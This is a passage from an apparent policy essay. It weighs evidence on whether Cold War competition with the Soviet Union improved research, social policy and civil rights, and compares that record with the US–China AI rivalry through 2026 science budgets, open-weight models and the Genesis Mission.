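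There is good reason to expect civilian research to benefit outsiders more than military research does. Governments keep much military research secret, while NASA and the NIH have offices whose job is to pass discoveries on to companies. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, meaning the design and improvement of particular products. Up to 32 cents of each extra civilian dollar went to basic research, which more people can use.

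Other researchers have found benefits from defence research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen (2025) found that public defence research in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, led to more private research and raised productivity. Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico found that American military build-ups raised output and productivity in the long run, and attributed this to the larger share of government spending that went to research during the build-ups. The evidence of benefits is therefore mixed for defence research and much stronger for civilian research.

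### Why the estimates differ

A multiplier of 0.3 and a return of 140% can be compatible because they measure different things. The multiplier compares spending with output at roughly the same time, in the industries that received the money. The return measures the whole economy's annual gain after a long delay. A programme could have a low multiplier and a high return if it produced useful knowledge but employed engineers who would have had other work anyway.

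Researchers still disagree about whether NASA's spending raised productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens repeated their analysis with NASA's budget changes alone, and national productivity again rose by about 0.2%, though it took longer. Kantor and Whalley followed NASA's contractors for more than 30 years after Sputnik and found no rise. Both findings could be right if NASA's discoveries spread evenly across the country, or came mainly from the laboratories and universities that Kantor and Whalley left out. But NASA's budget had only one very large rise and fall, in the 1960s and early 1970s, so anything else that affected productivity when NASA's effects were expected could distort the national estimate. Without NASA, the estimated effect of civilian research is about the same size but much less certain. I would put more weight on Kantor and Whalley's county study for the effects on contractors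 and their neighbours, and on Fieldhouse and Mertens's national study for civilian research in general.

Crowding out is another reason for low returns. NASA and its contractors expanded tenfold in five years, and a country can't train scientists that fast. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that the number of new doctorates in science and engineering doesn't clearly rise until seven or eight years after a budget increase, and peaks after about ten. The Moon landing came only eight years after Kennedy set the goal. NASA could use new graduates with first degrees, but most of its experienced researchers must have come from other work. Nobody has measured what that work would have produced, so we don't know how much the public lost as a result.

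Private research spending gives a more direct test. For each dollar that a budget increase added to civilian public research capital, private research capital rose by up to 20 cents, so civilian research did not crowd out private research overall. For each dollar added to defence research capital, private research capital rose by 85 cents after about five years, but later fell by as much as 88 cents. Companies may invest in research to win military contracts and cut back when the contracts run out. This pattern could also help reconcile the American results with those of Moretti and his colleagues, because a study covering only the first few years would include the rise but miss the fall. Private spending can also crowd out research. *The public origins of American innovation* (Phillips and Surico, 2026) describes private AI money as pulling the best scientists out of universities.

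### Three famous products

People who believe Cold War research benefited the public usually point to well-known products such as the integrated circuit, the internet and GPS. These cases matter because average returns can hide a few enormous successes. They also show how long the public waited, which is important because Fieldhouse and Mertens followed each budget change for only 15 years.

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented it in 1958 and 1959, largely with company money. The government contributed by buying chips when hardly anyone else would. The builders of the Apollo guidance computer and the second version of the Minuteman nuclear missile needed small, light, reliable electronics and could pay almost any price. In 1962 the government bought nearly all the chips made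 in the United States, at about $50 each. By 1968 it bought fewer than 40% of them, and the average price was below $3.

Those orders gave manufacturers practice at large-scale production, which made chips cheaper for everyone. Civilian policy had also helped, because a 1956 antitrust settlement made the telephone company AT&T license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, to other American firms for free. Pocket calculators brought chips to ordinary buyers in the early 1970s, about a decade after the first military orders. Cheap chips would very likely have arrived without the rivalry, since the invention came before the orders and computer makers also wanted smaller electronics, but the rivalry probably brought them some years sooner. Kantor and Whalley's method would miss this benefit because it went to buyers everywhere through lower prices.

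ARPA, the Pentagon agency founded after Sputnik, connected the first computers of the ARPANET in 1969 so that researchers at different sites could share expensive machines. The network used packet switching, which cuts a message into small pieces that travel separately and are reassembled at the other end. ARPA could pay for this without expecting a product, and it later supported work on the common rules that let separate networks join into an internet.

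Civilian bodies did much to bring the internet to the public. In the 1980s the NSF built a network for universities, and in the early 1990s it opened the way for commercial traffic. CERN, a European physics laboratory, developed the World Wide Web and made it free to use in 1993. Most households that went online did so after that, about 25 years after the first ARPANET connection.

Cold War rivalry deserves less credit for computer networks than for chips. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, independently developed packet switching in the 1960s with civilian uses in mind. France built an experimental packet network in the 1970s, and in the 1980s its telephone service put Minitel terminals, which offered directories, shopping and messages, into millions of homes. Neither country needed a race with a superpower to do this. People would have connected computers without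 American defence money, though it probably made the internet arrive earlier and become larger and more open than it otherwise would have.

The Pentagon approved the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973 to guide its forces and weapons, and launched the first satellite in 1978. A company would have struggled to finance it, because anyone with a receiver can use the signal without paying. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilian aviation free use of the system. But the military deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, when President Clinton ordered it to stop. Civilian accuracy then improved from about 100 metres to about 20 metres. The public therefore got the full benefit 27 years after the programme was approved, partly because the government withheld it for military reasons.

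Of the three cases, GPS best supports the claim that the public benefited. Europe's civilian equivalent, Galileo, began offering services only in 2016. But military spending alone did not create the commercial space industry. Gaetani and Whalley (2026), in *Old Space, New Space*, found that the largest surge in American space patents came in the 1990s, long after Apollo and after the Cold War had ended. By then the government had created a licensing system for private launches and allocated radio frequencies to commercial satellites, while GPS, telecommunications and the internet were creating demand. The timing fits the view that companies invent more when they can expect customers, though it doesn't prove that these policies caused the surge. Established aerospace firms, many of which had developed their expertise on government contracts, still produced most of the patents.

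The ARPANET and GPS both took longer than 15 years to reach most of the public, so Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates for defence research would miss much of their value. That is a reason not to treat defence spillovers as zero. But a few successes can't show that the average return was good, because nobody lists the missile parts and classified studies that never found another use.

### What a rival is good for

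A race rewards whoever finishes first, so it favours projects that engineers can complete with existing ideas over basic research, which rarely helps a country win within a decade. Military rivalry also favours secrecy, which stops other people from using the results. A government that wanted only to help the public would therefore spend more on basic and civilian research, and publish more, than one that wanted to beat the Soviet Union.

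The claim that the public benefited still holds if the realistic alternative was no research at all. Congress would probably not have paid for as much civilian science without the Soviet threat, and civilian science had high returns. How much the public gained then depended on how the government divided the money between civilian and defence research. At Fieldhouse and Mertens's rates of return, the civilian part of $100 million of research capital would eventually add $69–103 million a year to output if the money were divided as it was in 1965 (49% civilian). With the 1987 division (30% civilian), it would add $42–63 million a year. The defence part might add something too, but nobody has a reliable figure for it.

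Most of these gains would also arrive after the politicians who voted for the money had left office. How much the public benefits would then depend on people who were no longer thinking about the race, as it did when officials opened the internet to business and improved the civilian GPS signal.

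## Did competition with the Soviet Union improve social policy and civil rights?

The Cold War may also have changed how governments treated their own citizens. If workers or racial minorities might come to prefer communism, their government has a reason to offer them pensions, shorter hours or equal rights. It can do this through legislation, without any scientific discovery. Fear of communism produced such reforms, most clearly in countries where many people might have chosen communism. In the United States, that fear also helped defeat some reforms.

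### Fear of revolution after 1917

The Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm wrote in 1990 that social security, full employment and high wages in the West were "the result of fear", and that Stalin had been "good for the common people in the West". The reasoning is that rich people usually resist paying for social programmes, but will accept higher taxes if they think the alternative is a revolution that takes their property.

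Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, trace this effect to the years after the Bolshevik revolution of 1917. They argue that the threat must be credible, meaning that the opposition is strong enough to challenge the government and wants a different system, and that elites see clear signs of both. One such sign was a labour party joining the Communist International (Comintern), which Moscow set up in 1919 to support revolutionaries abroad, because employers in that country could no longer assume that the party only wanted better wages.

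Norway offers the most direct evidence because its leaders gave their reasons. Rasmussen and Knutsen recount in *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies* that attempts to pass an eight-hour working day failed in 1909 and 1915. In 1919 the Norwegian Labour Party joined the Comintern, and parliament passed the law. The head of the main employers' federation said that it had always fought such demands with every means it had, but must now give up some of its old principles. In 1920 the Conservative prime minister spoke of expecting "the hardest of civil wars". Once the danger had passed, politicians dropped the proposals they had not yet enacted, which is hard to explain if they had come to believe in reform.

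Rasmussen and Knutsen also found that countries where the Comintern invited parties or unions, or where soldiers and workers formed revolutionary councils, cut working hours more in the following years than others did. The difference held after they allowed for economic growth, experience of the war and the strength of social democratic parties. It was still visible at the end of the Cold War, probably because the communist parties founded in those years sustained the threat of revolution.

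However, Soviet Russia in 1919 was a poor country in the middle of a civil war. Norwegian employers feared Norwegian workers, who had a foreign example to follow. A powerful foreign state that few people at home want to imitate might not have the same effect.

### Did the two blocs compete in social spending?

Obinger and Schmitt's *Guns and Butter* (2011) was the first statistical test of this idea for the Cold War. It covered 16 West European countries and five communist ones from 1961 to 1989: the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Its measure of social spending included pensions, medical care, unemployment pay and several smaller benefits.

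They measured competition by whether a country raised its social spending after the rival bloc had done so. For Poland, for example, they used the previous year's average change in spending across the 16 Western countries, and for France, the average change across the five communist ones. They controlled for each country's earlier level of spending, income, growth, share of old people, employment, and lasting differences between countries. They had better data for the Western countries, so there they could also control for unemployment, trade, the parties in government and constitutional obstacles to new laws.

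The table shows by how many percentage points of GDP a country's social spending rose in the year after the rival bloc's social spending rose by one point.

| Countries responding | Period | Extra rise in spending | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocs | 1961–1989 | 0.28 | Yes |
| West only | 1961–1989 | 0.06 | No |
| West only | 1960s | −0.31 | No |
| West only | 1970s | 0.76 | Yes |
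| West only | 1980s | 0.10 | No |

Obinger and Schmitt conclude that competition drove welfare spending on both sides. But their evidence that Western governments responded to the East comes only from the 1970s, by which time the West had overtaken the communist countries in welfare spending. Fear of communism should have been strongest earlier, either in the 1950s, for which they had no data, or in the 1960s, when the communist countries still spent slightly more than the West. Obinger and Schmitt suggest that the easing of military tension in the 1970s shifted the competition from weapons to living standards. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

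Two other predictions failed. Countries close to the rival bloc did not respond more strongly than distant ones, and Western countries where the communist party won many votes did not respond more strongly than other Western countries.

The method also has a problem: in any one year, all 16 Western countries face the same Eastern average, so the 424 observations contain fewer than 30 different values of the supposed cause. Anything else that raised spending across the West a year after it rose in the East would look like competition. The oil crises of the 1970s may have done this. Obinger and Schmitt controlled for them and for common trends, and the result held, but it remains fragile with so few values.

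### Divided countries and the Eastern bloc

Case studies can show more directly whether politicians had the rival in mind. In *The Cold War and the welfare state in divided Korea and Germany*, Obinger and Lee (2013) chose two countries where the effect should be easiest to find, because people on each side could compare their lives with those of relatives across the border. The two mechanisms they identify are competition to provide more welfare than the rival, and demarcation, in which a government sets itself apart from the rival's system.

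West German Chancellor Konrad Adenauer announced a broad welfare reform in 1953, arguing that the country had to remain attractive to East Germans. His pension law of 1957 raised pensions sharply and tied them to wages. His government also presented its "social market economy" as an alternative to communist planning. *The Threat of Communism during Cold War* (Sant'Anna and Weller, 2019) reviews other cases, including South Korea, where American occupation authorities promoted an extensive land reform after North Korea had carried out one that southern socialists praised. The land reform probably mattered more to poor families than any pension law, since most Koreans lived by farming.

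In a chapter of *The Generosity of Social Policies in Socialist and Post-Socialist States* (Heinrich, Kaminska and colleagues, 2025), Obinger now argues that competition affected social policy much more in the communist countries than in the West. Communist governments could not claim that voters had chosen them, so they depended on providing a good life, and their citizens could see that life was better elsewhere. About three million people left East Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In the 1970s the East German government expanded maternity leave, raised pensions and began a programme to build more than a million apartments. By the 1980s it was spending over 20% of its budget on keeping basic goods cheap.

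East Germans benefited from these policies, but their country could not afford them. The government borrowed from Western lenders to import consumer goods. Obinger argues that the cost of welfare, weapons and police helped cause the system's collapse.

Obinger's chapter describes effects that differed across Western countries. In much of continental Europe, fear of communism brought Christian Democrats and Social Democrats together in coalitions that expanded welfare. In Britain, the rivalry mattered far more for the colonies than at home, which fits the timing. William Beveridge published his plan for British social insurance in 1942, when the Soviet Union was an ally, and in July 1945 voters elected the Labour government that later created the National Health Service, so the Cold War can't have been necessary for a Western welfare state.

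### Top incomes

If elites made concessions out of fear, their share of national income should have fallen. Sant'Anna and Weller tested this in 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1990, leaving out the United States because it influenced the events they studied. They listed 41 events that marked the spread or defence of communism, such as the Cuban revolution, and gave each event more weight in countries closer to it. The same event could therefore count for more in Denmark than in Portugal, which let them separate its effect from changes that affected every country at once. Obinger and Schmitt were less able to do this.

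They found that the richest 1% received a smaller share of income after nearby communist events, but the effect was small. They link the suppression of the 1953 uprising in East Berlin to a fall of 0.08 percentage points in France and 0.19 in Denmark, when the average share in their sample was about 8%. Wartime destruction and taxation did far more than fear of communism to reduce top incomes. A VoxEU column drawing on the historian Walter Scheidel's figures reports that the top 1% lost about half of their pre-war share in France around the Second World War, and a third in Britain.

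Some of the events also fit the theory badly. Soviet tanks crushing a workers' uprising would probably not make French workers more sympathetic to communism, and Obinger thinks such interventions discredited Western communist parties. The interventions may have made governments more afraid of the Soviet army, but it is less clear why that would lead to higher wages.

*A spectre has haunted the west* (Sant'Anna, 2015) used a different measure and found that top income shares were lower when the Soviet Union was militarily stronger relative to a country. The measure compares a country's military spending with the Soviet Union's and accounts for the country's distance from Moscow, according to *Did socialism keep capitalism equal* (2015), a post by the economist Branko Milanovic. The data run to 2010, so they include years after the Soviet Union collapsed, when top incomes were rising. But inequality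 in rich countries had begun to rise in the 1980s, before the collapse, and new technology and global trade may account for much of the increase.

Cold War military spending also reduced inequality, independently of any concessions. *The Cold War and the U.S. Labor Market* (Kuziemko, Onorato and Naidu, 2026) compares American states as military orders moved between them. For example, President Eisenhower's shift from conventional weapons to missiles moved work from the industrial Northeast and Midwest towards the Mountain West. States that gained orders gained factory jobs, and their incomes became more equal, though not during the build-up that began around 1979. Kuziemko and colleagues estimate that the decline in military production between the 1950s and the 1990s explains 29% of the fall in manufacturing employment per person and 8% of the rise in the top tenth's share of income.

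The military draft also reduced unemployment. In the 1950s, almost a quarter of men aged 18 to 24 were on active duty, which left fewer to compete for civilian jobs. This helped the men who stayed at home, though the benefit to those who went to fight is much more doubtful.

Research contracts had little or no effect on factory jobs or inequality. The gains came from orders for large quantities of equipment, which created jobs for people without degrees. A rivalry that mainly funds research would therefore help those workers less, even if it produced more useful inventions.

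### Segregation and the American image abroad

The best evidence that the Cold War affected civil rights comes from the legal historian Mary Dudziak's work in government archives. In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting the Black families in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case in which the Supreme Court ruled in May 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The department wrote that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and makes even friendly nations doubt American democracy. The brief quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who called discrimination "a source of constant embarrassment" in foreign relations. *Brown as a Cold War Case* (Dudziak, 2004) reports that State Department files are full of messages from diplomats that support Acheson's claim.

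Dudziak writes that the department's only stated reason for taking part was harm to foreign relations. This is an overstatement, because the brief begins with the federal government's duty to protect constitutional rights. It also describes segregation in Washington, where restaurants turned away Black Americans. The restaurants sometimes refused dark-skinned foreign officials by mistake, then served them after learning they were not American. The officials who wrote the brief seem to have cared about both constitutional rights and the country's embarrassment abroad.

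The government immediately publicised the ruling abroad. Its foreign radio service, the Voice of America, broadcast the news around the world, and the government's information service planned to show audiences in 90 countries a film of Black and white children going to school together. Every daily newspaper in India put the decision on its front page. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation that had brought the case, asked American ambassadors about the foreign reaction so it could argue that equality served the national interest.

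The Cold War's influence on the judges is harder to show. Their opinion in *Brown* doesn't mention foreign affairs. Dudziak argues that they were receptive to the government's argument because they had been deciding cases about communism for years. *Brown and Red* connects her findings with legal scholar Derrick Bell's 1980 argument that Black Americans gain equality only when it also serves white Americans' interests. But lawyers were winning cases against segregation before the Cold War began. In 1938 the Supreme Court ruled that Missouri had to provide a Black applicant with a legal education inside the state, since it provided one for white students.

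The desire to impress foreigners was also a weak reason to carry out the ruling. The Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* dismissed the ruling as one of the American "gestures intended for export" and pointed out that the Court had allowed a delay. This was propaganda, but it was partly right. Dudziak herself writes that the ruling improved the American image whether or not schools actually desegregated. Ten years after the ruling, only about 1 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. The large changes came after years of mass protest, when Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools.

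### Reforms that anti-communism blocked

Anti-communists often fought the people demanding these reforms. In 1950 the State Department cancelled the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who had criticised American racism while abroad. Opponents of desegregation called the movement a communist plot, and in 1963 the FBI began tapping Martin Luther King's telephones because of an adviser's alleged communist ties. Dudziak notes that the NAACP publicised its value to American foreign policy partly to protect itself from such accusations. Concern about the country's image therefore helped activists who presented their cause as patriotic and harmed those who criticised the United States too openly.

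The labour movement also suffered. A 1947 law denied unions the protection of federal labour law unless their leaders swore that they were not communists. In 1949 and 1950, one of the two national union federations expelled 11 unions it considered communist-controlled. The historian Ellen Schrecker, whom Sant'Anna and Weller cite, argues that the union laws of this period made unions more docile and less likely to press for higher wages. This also matters for the findings on military orders, because Kuziemko and colleagues found that the orders reduced inequality more where unions were strong.

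Supporters of national health insurance were also accused of communism. President Truman proposed it in 1945, and in 1949 the American Medical Association, which represented doctors, paid for a large campaign against it as "socialised medicine". The plan failed, but Congress had never passed one before the Cold War either, and President Roosevelt left health insurance out of the Social Security Act of 1935 because doctors opposed it. The Cold War gave opponents a better slogan, which may or may not have changed the result. Obinger's chapter argues more broadly that the Red Scare slowed the growth of the American welfare state in the late 1940s and 1950s, partly because investigators targeted reform-minded civil servants.

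Jacobin's *The Cold War Made It Harder for the Left to Win Social Democratic Reforms* (2022) takes the opposite view to Hobsbawm's. Jacobin's view fits the American record better, and Hobsbawm's the West German one. I think Rasmussen and Knutsen's conditions explain much of the difference. In France, Italy and Finland, communist parties won many votes after 1945, so other parties had to offer workers something better. American communists were too few to extract concessions, but opponents of reform could still discredit non-communists by calling them communists.

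### Aid, smallpox and proxy wars

Both powers also competed for the loyalty of other countries. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan, partly to keep it from turning communist. After the Cold War, aid from rich countries fell from 0.33% of their national income in 1992 to 0.22% in 1997, which suggests that rivalry had been one reason for giving it. But because of the rivalry, aid also went to useful allies, including dictators such as Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, who stole much of it.

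The greatest success was the eradication of smallpox, which still killed about two million people a year in the mid-1960s. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States provided money and experts, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the World Health Organization's intensified programme from 1967. The last natural case occurred in 1977. The Soviet government may have wanted its own project to match the American-backed campaign against malaria, so rivalry perhaps helped to start the work, but the two countries had to cooperate to finish it.

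The Cold War killed enormous numbers of people outside the two blocs. Kuziemko and colleagues cite three million dead in the Korean War and more than a million civilian deaths in Vietnam, compared with roughly 30,000 to 50,000 American deaths in each war. Anyone who counts Western pensions and school desegregation as benefits of the Cold War also has to count these deaths, most of which were among people who received none of the pensions.

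### Does China pose the same kind of challenge?

For competition with China to produce similar reforms, American leaders would have to fear that their citizens might prefer the Chinese system, and there is little sign that they do. No large American party or union wants to copy China's institutions, and China has no equivalent of the Comintern to organise one. China also promises workers less than the Soviet Union did. It does not promise them a guaranteed job, it bans independent unions, and in 2021 President Xi Jinping warned against a "welfarism" that makes people lazy. Obinger's chapter describes the new rivalry as one between democracy and autocracy, in which both sides have a form of capitalism.

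Americans who admire China usually admire its railways, factories and speed of construction. This could push the US government to build more, but gives it little reason to offer better pensions or stronger unions.

Some American politicians do worry about Chinese influence on public opinion. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell its American business or face a ban, partly because members feared that Beijing could manipulate what Americans saw. Anti-communists had also responded to the Soviet threat with restrictions, though on people rather than an app.

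Chinese leaders seem more afraid of losing their citizens' loyalty. An internal Communist Party document of 2013 warned officials against constitutional democracy, independent journalism and other ideas it called Western. China resembles East Germany in this respect, but its economy has performed far better, so its leaders have less need to buy support with benefits they can't afford. Censorship also makes it harder for Chinese citizens to compare their lives with those of Americans, whereas many East Germans could watch West German television.

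The competition for opinion in other countries looks more like the Cold War. Chinese officials regularly publicise American racism and violence, as Soviet officials did. When the United States criticised China over Hong Kong in May 2020, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman replied with "I can't breathe", the words of George Floyd, a Black man whom a police officer in Minneapolis had just killed. The House of Representatives later passed a police reform bill in Floyd's name, but the Senate did not. Foreign embarrassment was not enough to get the bill through Congress, whereas in 1954 the government had needed to persuade only nine Supreme Court justices. This is only one case, though, and many people opposed the bill for domestic reasons.

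## Is the US–China AI rivalry producing similar public benefits?

By December 2026, competition between American and Chinese companies had made capable AI much cheaper. But neither government had responded to the AI race by expanding science or education nearly as much as the United States did after Sputnik. The US government has put new money into AI for science, while the White House is asking Congress to cut funding for most other research. China's science budget is growing, but it was growing quickly long before people spoke of an AI race.

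### Cheap and open models

The most visible benefit so far is the supply of cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation into American companies that use them. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies chose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, since both can download the models for free.

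It is less clear how much of this saving reaches the public. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, costs $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, according to *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* (Paul, 2026). Suppose Airbnb paid those prices, and each exchange required reading 5,000 tokens and writing 500. The 80,000 daily exchanges would cost $520 a day, compared with $5,200 for a model ten times as expensive. Airbnb would save about $1.7 million a year, but its revenue is more than $11 billion, so guests would not notice. Cheap models matter more to start-ups and programmers, who may spend a large part of their budget on AI.

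Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 and compared it with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open-weight model. The table gives some of the results (Amazon, 2026). Scores are percentages, except in the last row, which uses the test's own 100-point scale.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own coding tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
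| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Ergo outperformed Kimi on Amazon's coding tasks and cost slightly less ($1.41 per task versus $1.58). Amazon keeps those tasks secret so that other developers can't tune their models to them, but Amazon also chose the tasks itself. Kimi scored higher on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon reported. Buyers can therefore get free models that match the best closed ones on some coding and office work, though not on harder scientific tasks.

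Ordinary commercial competition explains much of this. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) presents Ergo as a challenge to the leading AI companies on price. Amazon says its customers wanted models they could control and adapt. It also rents out computers, so it profits when cheap models lead people to run more AI. Ergo can hardly be a response to the House investigation, which began in April 2026, because Amazon spent 11 months building the system that trained it. Meta released the weights of its Llama models in 2023, largely to avoid depending on a rival's technology.

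The Chinese government may have pushed prices lower than commerce alone would have. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that China's State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. If so, Chinese taxpayers are helping to pay for the AI that American companies use. However, the committee wants to portray the models as a state strategy, and several American AI companies also run losses, which their investors cover. Nobody has shown what Chinese models would cost without state help.

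The committee also accuses Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models to imitate them. If this is true, some of the benefit comes from American research that the companies behind it tried to protect from copying. Such copying could eventually make expensive research less worthwhile for these companies, though they have kept increasing their spending so far.

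The rivalry could also cut off access to the cheap models. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and DoorDash estimates that replacing one of its models could take six months. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who warn that American restrictions would raise costs for companies and consumers. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, but the prediction is reasonable unless American open-weight models become as good and as cheap as Chinese ones.

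### American science budgets

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the closest recent equivalent to the laws that followed Sputnik. Many members of Congress supported it because they feared falling behind China. It provided about $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, most of it for factories. For science, it mainly authorised larger budgets but left later Congresses to provide the money.

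The CHIPS and Science Act authorised $18.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal year 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). But the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $8.8 billion, and the White House requested $4 billion.

The next table gives recent budgets in billions of dollars. The figures for the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) come from the House Science Committee. The 2026 figures for NASA and the Energy Department come from Scientific American's *Congress Proposes Strong Science Funding for 2026*, and the 2027 requests come from *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. NIST's 2026 figure excludes $663 million for one-off projects that members of Congress chose.

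| Agency | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Request compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 9.06 | 8.75 | 3.96 | −55% |
| NASA science | 7.33 | 7.25 | 3.8 | −47% |
| Energy Department, Office of Science | 8.24 | 8.4 | 7.3 | −13% |
| NIST | 1.16 | 1.18 | 0.85 | −28% |

The request would also cut funding for the NIH by about 13% and for the Pentagon's basic research by 9%, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). But it would raise military spending by more than 40%, to $1.5 trillion.

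The White House's proposed science cuts include a 32% cut to the NSF's basic AI research, although it wants more applied AI research at the defence and energy departments, according to Scientific American's *Trump administration proposes massive budget cuts to science*. Under these cuts, the NSF expects to fund only 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%.

Congress refused similar cuts for 2026 and may do so again. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reports that the Senate's drafts for 2027 would slightly increase the budgets for the NSF and NASA science, while the House committee backed cuts of 20% and 17% respectively. In early December the chambers had not agreed, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December.

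Fear of China probably helps protect some of this money. The Senate committee justifies its $24.9 billion for NASA partly by the need to "win the race against China to the Moon". But science also has supporters at home, as it did after the Cold War. At best, the rivalry has helped keep these budgets level. Federal research spending is now about 0.6% of GDP, down from a peak of 1.86% in 1964.

Agencies have also been slow to hand out the money Congress provides. By April 2026, the NIH had made about 10,000 awards that year, compared with around 18,000 by the same point in earlier years, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026).

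### The Genesis Mission

The main new American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years by connecting the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data to AI. In his order, Trump described the country as in a race for technological dominance, so the rivalry was at least part of the stated reason for the programme.

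In July 2026, the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in science. On the same day, the White House's science chief told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) lists where some of the money would come from. The Energy Department had set aside over $250 million for the first research awards. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million for 2026 and $1.3 billion for 2027, and NASA over $100 million in the next few years. Defense would provide about four-fifths of this government money, but the evidence of public benefit is much stronger for civilian research than for military research. Private partners promised another $800 million, which may include goods and services. For example, Google's $40 million consists of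 AI tokens and cloud credits, which may also get scientists used to its products.

Many of the Genesis Mission's projects could still benefit the public. The awards in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include work on fusion power, hardier crops, geothermal energy and enzyme design. These awards brought the programme to 297 projects after its first year. It is too early to say what discoveries they will lead to.

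It is also unclear how much of the money is new. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has denied reports that his office is taking funds from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). House appropriators support the mission's goals but told the Energy Department to use each programme's money for its original purpose, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. If Genesis does replace other research, that would be another case of crowding out.

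Gil has spent months asking Congress for more money for the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). President Kennedy had much less trouble getting money for the Moon programme.

### China's science budget and "AI Plus"

China's central government planned to spend about 398 billion yuan ($55 billion) on science and technology in 2025, 10% more than the year before. Total Chinese research spending, including by companies, rose from about 0.9% of GDP in 2000 to 2.7% in 2024.

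Most of that rise came before October 2022, when the United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips, so the AI race can't explain it. The controls may have accelerated the rise. China's central government planned to increase its science budget by only 2% in 2023, but by 10% in each of the next two years. In 2024 it set up a fund of 344 billion yuan to develop the domestic chip industry. The fund is a more direct response to the rivalry, but much of its money goes towards making chips that China could have bought abroad if the United States had allowed it.

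In August 2025 China's State Council announced "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through industry, research, public services and daily life. Its targets are for more than 70% of the population or economy, depending on how officials measure it, to use new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Hospitals and schools are among the intended users. The targets measure how widely people use AI, so meeting them would not show that, for example, patients had become healthier.

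### Education, health and income support

Neither government appears to have greatly expanded health care or income support in the name of AI competition. Both have introduced AI education programmes, but these are small compared with the American response to Sputnik.

The Energy Department started a graduate fellowship in October 2026 to train scientists in AI. *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) describes it as a way to build a domestic workforce. But Congress cut the NSF's budget for science education from $1.17 billion in 2025 to $938 million in 2026, and the White House wants to reduce it to $428 million. The White House would also cut federal work-study, which pays students for part-time jobs, by about 90%, but keep the maximum grant for low-income students at $7,395.

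The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025, shows the same priorities. It gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI. It also ended a federal loan programme for new graduate students, whereas the law that followed Sputnik created the first federal student loans. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the act would leave about 10 million more people without health insurance by 2034.

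China has gone further in teaching AI at school. Schools in Beijing, for example, have had to provide at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since autumn 2025. China also expanded support for families in 2025, paying 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three and making the final year of preschool free. Its leaders introduced these family benefits mainly because the birth rate had fallen. A government can therefore expand social benefits during a great-power rivalry for unrelated reasons.

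### Offers to poorer countries

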